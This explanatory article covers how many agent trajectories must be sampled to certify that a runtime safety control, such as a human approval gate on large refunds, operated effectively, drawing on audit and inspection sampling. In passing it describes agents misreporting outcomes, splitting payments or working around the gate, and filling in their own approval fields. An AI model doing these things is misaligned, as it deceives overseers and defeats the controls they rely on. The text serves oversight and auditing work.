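# How many agent trajectories must be sampled to certify that a safety control works

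## What it means to attest that a control worked

To attest that a safety control on AI agents worked, an organisation states in writing that the control did its job over some period and backs the statement with evidence. Because there may be many thousands of agent runs, the evidence usually comes from a sample of trajectories, which are the records of individual runs. The sample size depends on p, the failure rate the organisation wants to rule out. If reviewers check a random sample of about 3/p independent trajectories and find no control failures, they can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p. They need about 300 trajectories to support a claim that the control fails in fewer than 1 run in 100, and about 3,000 for fewer than 1 in 1,000.

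The arithmetic rests on assumptions that often fail for agents. A thousand runs of the same model can share one fault, in which case they may provide much less information than a thousand independent runs. The operator may replace the model halfway through the quarter. Human and automated reviewers miss some of the failures in the trajectories they review. If a failure must happen less than once in a million runs, 3/p is 3 million clean trajectories, which may be more than the agent produces in the whole period.

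### Agents, trajectories and controls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists its three components as the model, the tools it can use (such as a payment system or a customer database) and the instructions that define its behaviour. The agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool, and the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a turn limit.

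A trajectory is the full record of one such run, including its inputs, tool calls, outputs and effects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word a little more narrowly, for the record of the interaction, and calls the state of the environment afterwards the outcome. Checking a control requires both, because the record can be wrong about the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, or report that it is waiting for approval when the payment ledger shows that the money has already left. Anthropic also points out that agents behave differently from run to run, even on the same task. One good run is therefore weak evidence about the next, whereas one test may be enough for software that does the same thing every time.

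A runtime control acts while the agent is running, to prevent or catch a forbidden action. Some controls are filters that scan inputs or outputs. Others are approval gates. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. The model can still decide to call the tool, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends reserving such gates for high-risk actions, because people who have to approve everything end up approving without checking. It also recommends logging every approval decision with the time and the reviewer's identity.

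An auditor would later sample logs of this kind, and some systems produce them automatically. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes Aegis, a program that sits between the model's decision to call a tool and the execution of the call. Aegis checks the call against a policy, then writes a signed record of the tool, its arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. The records are chained so that later tampering leaves a trace. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should attach to the trajectory and its checkable evidence rather than to the model. They counted titles at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found roughly 8 to 12 times as much work on training as on deployment. An attestation about a past quarter has to rest on what the agents did in that quarter, even if the model matters more than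 this argument implies.

A deviation is an occasion when the control should have operated as prescribed but did not. It need not lead to harm. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of the required approval but may still be proper. Auditors therefore expect errors in the accounts to be rarer than deviations.

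### A support agent and its refund gate

Suppose a customer-support agent runs 1,000,000 trajectories in a 90-day quarter, and company policy requires human approval before any refund above $500. One trajectory in 200 involves a single such refund, and the rest involve none, so this control should operate 5,000 times in the quarter, or about 56 times a day. Each occasion on which the policy requires the control to operate is an opportunity. The population is the complete set of opportunities that the attestation covers, which here is all 5,000.

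The figures are invented, but the situation is ordinary. OpenAI lists authorising large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, and a sample test in Anthropic's article requires a support agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund to 100 or less.

### Sound design, actual operation and the period covered

At the end of the quarter, the company wants to tell its customers or its board that the refund gate worked. That could mean that the gate was well designed or that it ran as intended. Auditors treat these as separate claims. *AS 2201*, the standard on internal control from the regulator PCAOB, calls a control's design effective if the control would meet its objective whenever competent people operate it as prescribed. It calls the control's operation effective if the control actually runs that way.

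Suppose the gate checks each payment separately. An agent that refunds $900 as two payments of $450 never triggers it. The gate has operated as prescribed, so a count of deviations would find none, but the control has a deficiency in design because the customer received a large refund that nobody approved. Now suppose the rule covers split payments, but the gate lets a $700 refund through whenever the approval service is slow to respond. The design is then sound, and the deficiency is in operation. Counting deviations in a sample measures operation. It exposes a bad design only if a reviewer happens to notice that the rule is flawed.

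Auditors get evidence about design from other procedures. They question staff, inspect documents and perform walkthroughs, following a single transaction through the company's systems from beginning to end. Tests with staged attacks provide similar evidence for agents. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before any took effect. *Auditable Agents* presents this result as a sign that such control points are practical, but does not claim that one runtime layer solves agent safety. The result is useful evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that a particular company had it switched on throughout the summer.

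An attestation must also specify the date or period it covers. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), its edition of the international standard ISAE 3402, covers reports on companies that provide services to other companies. A "type 1" report covers the description and design of the controls on a specified date. A "type 2" report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period, and the auditor must describe the tests and their results. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) sets out the same structure for SOC 2 reports, which cover matters such as security and privacy. Leading AI companies already obtain SOC 2 reports, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that assurance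 in the industry remains largely confined to narrow technical domains. They propose, among other things, audits of whether controls function in live production, which would include a claim about the refund gate over a whole quarter.

A claim that a control worked over a period needs evidence from across that period. Under the PCAOB's standard, an opinion on controls at year-end can rest on evidence from less than the full year, but an auditor who wants to rely on a control for longer must show that it operated effectively throughout that time. A company that samples only the last week of a quarter therefore learns little about the other twelve weeks. Good results in one quarter also don't guarantee good results in the next. The standard's model audit report includes a warning that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

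### Auditors and inspectors

The methods for making such claims from samples come from two older fields, one of which is auditing. The PCAOB defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Its standard, which dates from 1983, contains an example that agrees with the 3/p rule. If an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent and finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent is acceptably low, but finding two deviations would make that risk unacceptably high.

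The auditor decides how far to rely on the control. If the approval of payments worked all year, the auditor can examine fewer payments directly than if it did not. Some error is tolerable because checking every item would usually cost more than the remaining risk justifies. The direct checks also give the auditor another chance to find an error in the accounts.

Audit samples can be small partly because auditors have this second line of evidence. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, in which the UK's audit regulator compared seven large firms, found that they test between 10 and 60 occurrences of a control that operates many times a day, and that they mostly choose the sample size on the assumption that there will be no deviations. At 95 percent confidence, ten clean items rule out only deviation rates above about 26 percent. The firms reserve samples that small for low-risk controls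 from which they need little assurance. A company that attests to its refund gate without checking its refunds in any other way cannot simply use the same sample sizes.

Factory inspectors have a clearer decision to make. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, credits Harold Dodge and Harry Romig with popularizing acceptance sampling and traces its first use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the army could not test them all, but if it tested none, soldiers might discover the duds in battle. Inspectors also sample when checking everything would be too expensive or too slow, and those are the reasons to sample agent records.

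The inspector draws a random sample from a lot, which is a batch produced under uniform conditions, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. NIST stresses that the purpose is to make this decision, not to estimate the quality of the lot. A plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number, the largest number of defects with which the lot still passes. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan in which the inspector checks 51 items from a lot of 500 and accepts the lot if no more than 5 are defective. The plan accepts about 96 percent of lots in which 5 percent of the items are defective, and about 20 percent of lots in which 15 percent are. Smaller differences in quality take larger samples to detect, so to be equally strict with lots that are 8 percent defective, the inspector would have to check 226 items, nearly half the lot.

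The same chapter extends the method to administrative records. If a sample from some period contains too many faulty records, the organisation may check every record from that period and redo the faulty ones. The company with the refund gate could do the same after a bad result, since 5,000 refunds is a manageable number to check. But if the model changed during the quarter, conditions were hardly uniform, so the quarter may not count as a single lot.

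### Setting the terms of the claim

Before drawing a sample, the company has to choose a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which it would still call the control effective. No sample can establish a rate of exactly zero, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time. For auditors who rely heavily on a control, the PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5 percent or possibly less. For the refund gate, 5 percent would mean up to 250 unapproved refunds in the quarter, worth more than $125,000 in total, and many companies would struggle to call that a working control. At 1 percent, the limit would be 50 refunds. The company has to judge which rate is acceptable based on how much damage a deviation can do and what else would catch it.

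The sample must also be random, meaning that a chance procedure picks the items, here with an equal chance for every item in the population. Picking records by hand without a system is not random, even when the person tries to be fair. The FRC calls this haphazard selection and warns that it carries a greater risk of bias. In several audits, it found that the team had recorded haphazard selection as random. Agent trajectories are normally stored in a database, so a random number generator can select them with little effort.

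The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. From each sample, the method produces an upper bound, the highest deviation rate still compatible with what the reviewers found. At a 95 percent confidence level, if the company drew many samples from the same quarter, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Auditors often read the figure as a 95 percent probability that what they tested is in order, but that is a separate claim and needs further assumptions.

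Even a careful company can make two mistakes. Suppose it sets the tolerable rate at 1 percent and passes the gate only if the sample contains no unapproved refunds. If 100 of the 5,000 large refunds went out without approval, the true rate is 2 percent, but the sample may miss all of them. The company would then certify a control that it should have failed, which is a false pass. If only 10 went out without approval, the rate is 0.2 percent, which is within tolerance, but one of the 10 may turn up in the sample and cause a false fail.

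Inspectors call the chance of a false pass the customer's risk and the chance of a false fail the producer's risk, after the party that bears the loss. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they customarily allow 10 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second. In the PCAOB's view, an auditor who wrongly distrusts a control does some unnecessary work but normally still reaches the right conclusion about the accounts, whereas one who wrongly trusts a control may miss a serious error. Attestations about agents have the same asymmetry, so reviewers usually start from the risk of a false pass when choosing a sample size. For a fixed number of trajectories, a stricter passing rule lowers that risk but fails more controls that work. Only a larger sample reduces both risks.

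## What counts as a deviation, and out of how many chances

A deviation rate is a fraction, and the company must define its numerator and denominator before anyone draws a sample. Suppose 50 large refunds went out without approval last quarter, and the support agent averages ten tool calls per trajectory. Those 50 failures can give three very different rates, depending on the denominator.

| Unit | Number in the quarter | Rate with 50 unapproved refunds |
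|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 10,000,000 | 0.0005 percent |
| Trajectory | 1,000,000 | 0.005 percent |
| Opportunity (a refund above $500) | 5,000 | 1 percent |

Only the rate per opportunity measures how well the gate works when the policy requires it to act. The other two depend mostly on how often customers ask for large refunds. If the agent handled another million simple enquiries next quarter, the rate per trajectory would halve even though the gate had not improved.

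### Choosing the unit

Many evaluations of agents count by trajectory, which they often call an episode. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated testing framework, reports an "unsafe tool-call rate" that is the share of episodes containing such a call. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) also scores each episode as either containing a violation or not, so one violation counts the same as ten. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports its main results per triggered event, meaning per situation in which a safety rule applies. If results were counted by trajectory, a robot that meets more dangerous situations could score worse than one that meets fewer, even if both handle each situation equally well.

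The choice greatly affects what a clean sample proves. If reviewers draw 3,000 trajectories at random and find no unapproved refund, they can state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 trajectory in 1,000 contains one. But 1 in 1,000 of the quarter's 1 million trajectories is 1,000, and there were only 5,000 large refunds, so the gate could still be failing about a fifth of the time.

Counting opportunities leads to nearly the same answer. One trajectory in 200 involves a large refund, so the sample of 3,000 contains about 15 of them. If the gate works on all 15, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 18 percent. The bound also varies with how many large refunds a sample happens to contain. With no failures, a sample with 8 would give a bound of 31 percent, and one with 23 would give 12 percent.

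The company can avoid the problem by sampling from the 5,000 refunds directly. About 300 sampled refunds with no deviations would support a claim that at most 1 percent of refunds deviate. Finding 300 refunds by sampling from all trajectories at random would take about 60,000 trajectories.

Direct sampling requires a list of opportunities. For refunds, the payment ledger provides one, but many controls have no such list. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A control on irreversible actions would thus have about 8 opportunities in 1,000 random calls. The company could have a model flag such calls and then sample from the flagged ones. Any that the model missed would be left out of the population, so reviewers should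 also check a random sample of the unflagged calls.

Anthropic analysed calls individually because it had no reliable way to link customers' requests into sessions. It notes that its sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls. Reviewers who pick random calls and then read the whole trajectory around each one will also oversample runs with many calls, because a run with 100 calls is 20 times as likely to be picked as a run with 5.

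*Audit Sampling*, an older guide for US accountants, advises auditors to fit the sampling unit to the control. If the policy requires a signature on each payment voucher, the unit can be the voucher. If one voucher pays several invoices and each needs its own authorisation, the unit can be the line on the voucher. A narrow unit can also save work, because an auditor who selects a ten-line invoice has to check all ten lines.

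A rate per trajectory is still the right figure for some claims. A customer may want to know whether anything went wrong in a run or a day's work, however many chances there were. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), which tested an AI assistant, gives a formula for converting a rate per task into this kind of figure. If each of n independent tasks goes wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 5 percent chance per task and 50 tasks, that is more than 92 percent.

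### An error in the denominator

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) correct a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of their work. They built software in which an independent check, rather than the agent, decides whether a task is finished. To test the checks, they made 271 altered versions of finished work. The alteration ruined the work in 209 of them, which the checks should have rejected, and was harmless in the other 62. The checks accepted none of the 209.

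The earlier version put the rate of false acceptance at 1.4 percent or less by dividing by all 271 items, a mistake that an outside review found. Of those items, 62 were harmless and could not reveal the fault, because a check cannot wrongly accept work that is fine. The other 209 support a weaker bound of 1.8 percent. Both bounds come from a formula slightly more cautious than the 3/p rule.

The difference was small because most test items could reveal the fault. In a random sample of the support agent's trajectories, only 1 in 200 can reveal a gate failure, so presenting the bound of 0.1 percent per trajectory as the gate's failure rate would be wrong by a factor of about 180.

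The 1.8 percent also applies only to the kinds of damage in the test, and the team had already used the same test to find and repair faulty checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore left the repaired checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, removing a work product's content but keeping its structure. The checks accepted 21 of the 67 altered items, but seven of the 21 were not actually ruined. For example, one rule banned fixed pauses in test code, and emptying the code had removed the pauses, so the check was right to accept it. The team removed these seven from both the numerator and the denominator, which left 14 false acceptances in 60 items, or 23.3 percent.

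### Attempts, deviations and harms

A deviation doesn't always cause harm, so the company should count deviations and harms separately. According to the PCAOB, a deviation leads to an error in the accounts only if the deviation and the error occur on the same transaction. Suppose 1 percent of large refunds skip approval, and a human approver would have refused 5 percent of all large refunds. If the two are unrelated, only 0.05 percent of large refunds skip approval and would have been refused, which is two or three in the quarter.

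For agents, they may well be related, because an agent trying to complete a task has most reason to find a way around the gate when the approver would refuse. In the worst case, none of the 50 unapproved refunds should have gone out. A low deviation rate therefore limits the harm from skipped approvals, but the company has to look at the individual cases to learn how much harm there was. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of each deviation, and says an irregularity calls for a wider inquiry than an error does.

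Harm can also occur without a deviation. If the approver accepts a fraudulent claim, the company loses the money even though the gate operated as prescribed. Such losses are evidence about the approver or the policy, and they belong in a separate count.

When the gate stops an attempt, the control has worked, so the attempt counts as an opportunity and not as a deviation. Attempts are still worth counting, because a company that looked only at completed violations could greatly underestimate how much it relies on the gate. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one set of tests in which Llama 3.1, an older model, attempted violations in 82 percent of cases and completed them in 41 percent. The study measured the two rates under different conditions, so the gap is not simply the share that a control blocked.

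### Hard cases

Reviewers should agree on how to treat awkward cases before they see the sample, because afterwards they will know which ruling lets the control pass. *Audit Sampling* gives the example of a paid invoice without the stamp "Paid", which auditors can count as a deviation if the organisation's procedure requires that stamp. Auditors can leave out steps they don't rely on. If a purchase order needs four approvals and the auditor thinks one is enough, the auditor need not count it as a deviation when the other three are missing.

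The refund policy requires approval before the money leaves, so a late approval counts as a deviation even if the approver would have agreed at the time. The company relies on the timing because approval is meant to prevent bad refunds, and once the money has gone, the approver can only try to get it back.

Whether a successful retry after a block counts as a deviation depends on the policy and on whether the retry was approved. Suppose an approver rejects a $900 refund, the agent asks again with a better explanation, and the approver agrees. This is not a deviation if the policy allows a second request. If the second request goes through without approval, it is a deviation. *Auditable Agents* describes a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and a person approves a modified version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent worked around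 the policy.

Retries also affect the denominator. If the gate stops a refund 19 times and lets it through unapproved on the twentieth, the failure rate is 5 percent per call and 100 percent per refund. The company should count each refund once, however many calls it took, because the money has been paid out. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that a check which wrongly passes 1 percent of attempts will pass nearly 10 percent of faulty items if the agent has ten tries at each. This assumes a constant error rate, and they suspect that the rate may rise as the agent adapts to each rejection.

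A control that fires for the wrong reason has deviated, even if the outcome is correct. The gate might stop a $700 refund only because the customer's address contains an invalid character. No money leaves, but the gate has not applied the $500 rule, and the next such refund with a valid address would go through. A count of outcomes would record this deviation as a success. But if the policy requires the gate to stop all refunds whenever the approval service is down, a stop for that reason is correct. Reviewers need to know which rule triggered the stop to tell such cases apart.

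The policy does not require the gate to act on a $120 refund, so holding one up is an unnecessary block, which counts as neither an opportunity nor a deviation. The company should still count these mistakes, because a gate that blocks everything would have a deviation rate of zero. It should measure them separately, as a share of the refunds the gate should have let through. Aegis, the program that blocked all 48 attacks in *Auditable Agents*, also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. Pooling the two groups would give 542 correct decisions out of 548, about 99 percent, but that figure would still be about 95 percent if Aegis had missed half the attacks.

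A denominator can also be zero. One test set in *Bounded Loops* contained no harmless alterations, so the checks could not have rejected any wrongly. Bhardwaj and colleagues report the false rejection rate for that set as "not measured" rather than zero. The company should do the same for a quarter without any large refunds.

Some policies require several controls to work together. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat such a combination as a single procedure. If a refund needs both an identity check and an approval, a refund that lacks one or both counts as one deviation.

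### Refunds that are not on the list

Reviewers can find deviations only among the items on the list they sample from. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items will not reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for goods that the company shipped but never recorded as sales should sample the shipping documents instead.

For the refund gate, the payment ledger is a better source to sample from than the log of approval requests, because the ledger shows all the money that left, whichever route it took. The log is the most convenient list, but it contains only refunds that reached the gate. If a software fault sends some refunds around the gate, a sample of any size from the log will miss them.

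Comparing the two lists is also a quick test in itself, because the company doesn't have to read any trajectories. If the ledger contains 5,000 refunds above $500 and the log has a matching approval for only 4,900, then 100 refunds, or 2 percent, have no recorded approval.

The ledger may be incomplete too. *Audit Sampling* describes an auditor who selects vouchers from a filing cabinet. If someone has already removed some vouchers, the auditor's conclusion applies only to those that remain. The guide recommends selecting from a source that the company has reconciled with independent records, such as its bank statements. The support agent's operator could reconcile the ledger the same way, and could check the number of stored trajectories against the model provider's bills.

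The count also depends on which calls the software records. *The Verifier Tax* counts only executed calls as tool calls and leaves out those that a verifier rejected. That is a reasonable way to describe an agent's activity, but it would ruin a test of a filter. If the filter stops 95 of 100 forbidden calls, a list of executed calls contains only the 5 failures.

### Records that reviewers cannot examine

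Sometimes a refund is on the list but its record is missing or unreadable. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative should consider why, and should ordinarily count the item as a deviation. Suppose the company samples 300 refunds and cannot find the records for 6. If it drops those 6 refunds, it has 294 clean refunds and a bound of about 1 percent. If it counts them as deviations, the sample's deviation rate is 2 percent and the gate fails.

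The strict rule makes sense because records often don't go missing at random. For example, the crash that let a refund through may also have destroyed the log entry. The company can still look for other evidence, such as the approver's messages, before counting the item against the control.

*Bounded Loops* shows what can happen without this rule. At one stage, 84 of 233 test items returned a message that the check could not run, and the software left them out of the denominator. The remaining items gave a perfect score. The checks had in fact found empty or malformed work but reported it under the wrong code. Another 24 tasks were missing from the results, even as errors, because the measuring software could read only one type of check. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed this by making the test fail whenever an eligible task produces no verdict, and a company could apply the same rule to its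 sampled refunds.

### What the log must contain

A record can also exist but not show whether the agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* allows three verdicts when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. If a rule depends on information that none of the relevant records contain, the verdict is always that the record is insufficient, however many events the system logs.

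To decide whether a refund complied with the policy, a reviewer needs at least its amount, the approver's identity and decision, and the times of approval and payment. If the system doesn't log the time of approval, reviewers cannot rule out a late approval for any of the 5,000 refunds, however many they sample. The company has to fix the log before the quarter starts because it cannot recover the missing times later. *Audit Sampling* gives similar advice about controls that leave no paper trail, such as bridge toll collection, which auditors must plan in advance to observe on selected days.

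The log must also connect related events. A $700 approval at 10:02 and a $700 payment at 10:05 may belong to different customers, so each approval needs an identifier that ties it to one payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes recording what happened from recording how the events relate.

A missing entry is harder to interpret. If the log shows no approval for a refund, perhaps nobody approved it, or perhaps the software failed to record the approval. *Auditable Agents* suggests that systems could mark the start and end of each phase, such as an approval, but describes the problem as unsolved. Until a company can tell which happened, it should treat a missing approval as a deviation unless it finds other evidence of approval.

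Reviewers also need to know who wrote the entry. An "approved" field that the agent filled in is not evidence that a person approved anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation, where a check relies on a value supplied by the party being checked. They found three cases in their own software. In one, the software recorded which check had run based on what the check itself reported.

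Finally, someone may have changed the log. *Auditable Agents* ranks protection in four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are linked so that altering one breaks the chain, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Signing an old log shows only that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works related to agent traces and found little reporting of protection against tampering, so a company should not assume that its agent software protects its logs.

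Even a complete and secure log is enough to determine compliance only with rules that a machine could check, such as a requirement that a person approve the refund before payment. *Auditable Agents* excludes rules that require judgement, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. A reviewer applying such a rule can misread a complete record.

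## Sample sizes when no deviation is found

Under the simplest sampling plan, the company passes the refund gate only if the sample contains no deviations. The number of refunds to review then depends on the deviation rate the company wants to rule out and the confidence level it chooses. To calculate that number, the company assumes the gate is too unreliable to certify and works out how likely it would be to produce a sample with no deviations by chance.

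### Deriving the formula

Suppose the gate fails on 1 refund in 100. A refund picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being clean. If failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that two refunds are both clean is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. The chance that 100 are all clean is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. It falls to 13 percent for 200 refunds and first drops below 5 percent at 299. A company that reviews 299 refunds therefore has less than a 5 percent chance of passing a gate that fails this often.

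For any deviation rate p, the chance that n independent refunds are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The company chooses α, the largest chance of a false pass that it will accept, which is 5 percent at a confidence level of 95 percent. It then solves (1 − p)^n = α. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α, and dividing gives

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. With p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the company needs 299 refunds. It doesn't have to repeat the calculation for worse gates, because a higher deviation rate makes a clean sample even less likely. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same result for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements, and warns that invoices from one supplier may not be independent.

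When p is small, n is about 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. Conversely, after n clean results, the exact upper bound on the deviation rate is 1 − α^(1/n), which at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 90 percent confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 99 percent it becomes 4.6.

The shortcut gives a slightly cautious bound. With 20 clean results, it gives 15 percent, while the exact figure is 14 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995), a note for surgeons, recommends the shortcut for samples of more than 30.

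### The rule of three in medicine

The standard reference for the rule is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", but the rule appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell the 1983 article's main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes scans clearer) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction.

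The upper bound on the new agent's risk is still 3/167, or 1.8 percent, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new agent is no worse, doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction. A company that wants to show that a new gate is at least as good as an old one has the same problem. If the old gate was already good, a short clean record is only weak evidence that the new one matches it.

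Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published reports of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. The reports included no injuries to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds nevertheless ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients. The bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to only 25 patients, and the same bound applies to a company that reviews 25 refunds and reports that the gate worked every time.

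The bound is the worst rate that still fits the sample, so it is usually a poor estimate of the actual rate. According to the drug-safety guide, the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in trials look more common than it is. Using the bound as an estimate can also lead to the wrong decision, as Winkler and colleagues show with the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound for the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate was lower and gave her a 5.3 percent chance, so the seemingly cautious bound had made a real illness look less likely. A company could make the same mistake if it used such a bound to decide whether an alert about an unapproved refund was probably a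 false alarm.

### Sample sizes for different claims

The table shows how many independent results, all without deviations, a company needs to claim that the deviation rate is below a given level. The results can be refunds or trajectories, as long as the claim uses the same unit.

| Deviation rate to rule out | 90 percent confidence | 95 percent confidence | 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
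| 10 percent | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5 percent | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 percent | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many results. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent cuts the permitted chance of a false pass to a fifth and takes only about 54 percent more results. If a reviewer needs five minutes per refund, the 299 refunds for 95 percent confidence take about 25 hours and the 459 for 99 percent take about 38. Claiming a rate below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence would take about 250 hours.

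A company that can review a few hundred trajectories can therefore claim with 99 percent confidence that the deviation rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is below 0.1 percent. These figures apply only when the sample contains no deviations. If one turns up, the company needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

### How many records auditors check

Auditors use the same formula, mostly in the top two rows of the table. At 95 percent confidence, *Audit Sampling* lists samples with no deviations of 149 items for a tolerable rate of 2 percent, 74 for 4 percent, 49 for 6 percent and 29 for 10 percent, all of which match the formula exactly. In the guide, tolerable rates of 2 to 7 percent correspond to substantial reliance on a control, and 11 to 20 percent to little reliance.

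The PCAOB suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent or less when the auditor plans to rely heavily on a control, and 10 percent or more when the auditor plans to rely on it less, or also questions staff and watches the control in use. The standard mentions a 5 to 10 percent risk of trusting a control too much, which corresponds to 90 to 95 percent confidence. Its example for a 5 percent rate uses 60 items with no deviations, one more than the formula requires.

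Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the national offices of six large international firms how they choose their samples. The five that gave figures typically use 90 to 95 percent confidence, plan for no deviations and tolerate deviation rates of 5 to 10 percent, which implies samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm sometimes goes as low as 60 percent confidence, at which nine items without a deviation would be enough for a tolerable rate of 10 percent. That is close to the smallest samples in the FRC's review.

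Most of the six firms also use the same sampling approach for public and private clients, even though the risks differ. They sample less often when a control is automated. The refund gate is partly automated, but depends on human approvers, an approval service that may be slow, and an agent whose behavior varies between runs. Testing it once or twice would therefore not show that it worked all quarter.

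Samples of this size would not be enough on their own for the refund gate. A tolerable rate of 10 percent allows 500 unapproved refunds in the quarter, and even 5 percent allows 250. If 50 of the 5,000 refunds skipped approval, a sample of 59 would include none of them 55 percent of the time. If 250 skipped approval, a sample of 22 would include none of them about a third of the time.

Auditors don't use larger samples partly because of the cost. *Audit Sampling* lists samples of 234 and 361 items in one table, but notes that they are only illustrations and that testing a control on that scale may not be worth the cost. For the refund gate, a claim of less than 1 percent requires a sample of at least 299.

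### The auditors' reply

Auditors would answer that a sample is only part of their evidence, which is why the PCAOB warns that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing. Its standard includes a simple model of how other evidence reduces the sample needed for direct checks of the accounts. A serious error goes unnoticed only if it arises and the company's controls, the auditor's other procedures and the sample all miss it. The model multiplies these four chances. Suppose the auditor wants the product to be at most 5 percent and assumes that an error is certain to arise. If the controls would miss it half the time and the other procedures 30 percent of the time, the sample can miss it 33 percent of the time, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.05. In the clean-sample formula, a 33 percent chance of missing a 5 percent rate requires 22 items, compared with 59 for a 5 percent chance.

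A respondent at one firm told Christensen and colleagues that the firm accepts 30 percent confidence for a direct check of the accounts when other evidence is strong and the risks are low, but requires 95 percent when other evidence is weak and the risks are high.

For the refund gate, comparing the payment ledger with the approval log could serve as other evidence, since the comparison covers every refund. But the checks must be able to fail independently. If the approval service records approvals that nobody gave, the comparison and the sample may both miss the problem, and multiplying their chances of missing it would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The PCAOB says its model is not a complete formula. A company with no evidence beyond 59 clean refunds should claim only that its deviation rate is below 5 percent.

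### Why the size of the population hardly matters

A random pick has the same 1 percent chance of finding a deviation whether 50 of 5,000 refunds deviate or 50,000 of 5 million. Population size affects the required sample size only because reviewers don't check the same refund twice. Each clean refund they set aside leaves the deviations slightly more concentrated in the rest. If the first 290 of the 5,000 refunds were clean, the 50 deviations would make up 1.06 percent of the remaining 4,710.

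The hypergeometric formula takes this into account. If a population of N items contains D deviations, the chance that a random sample of n items is clean is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the refund gate, N is 5,000, and a deviation rate of 1 percent makes D equal to 50. The first refund is clean with probability 4,950/5,000, the second with probability 4,949/4,999 if the first was clean, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives a result below 5 percent once there are 290 of them. The company can therefore review 290 refunds instead of 299.

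The next table shows the sample size needed to rule out a 1 percent deviation rate at 95 percent confidence in populations of different sizes.

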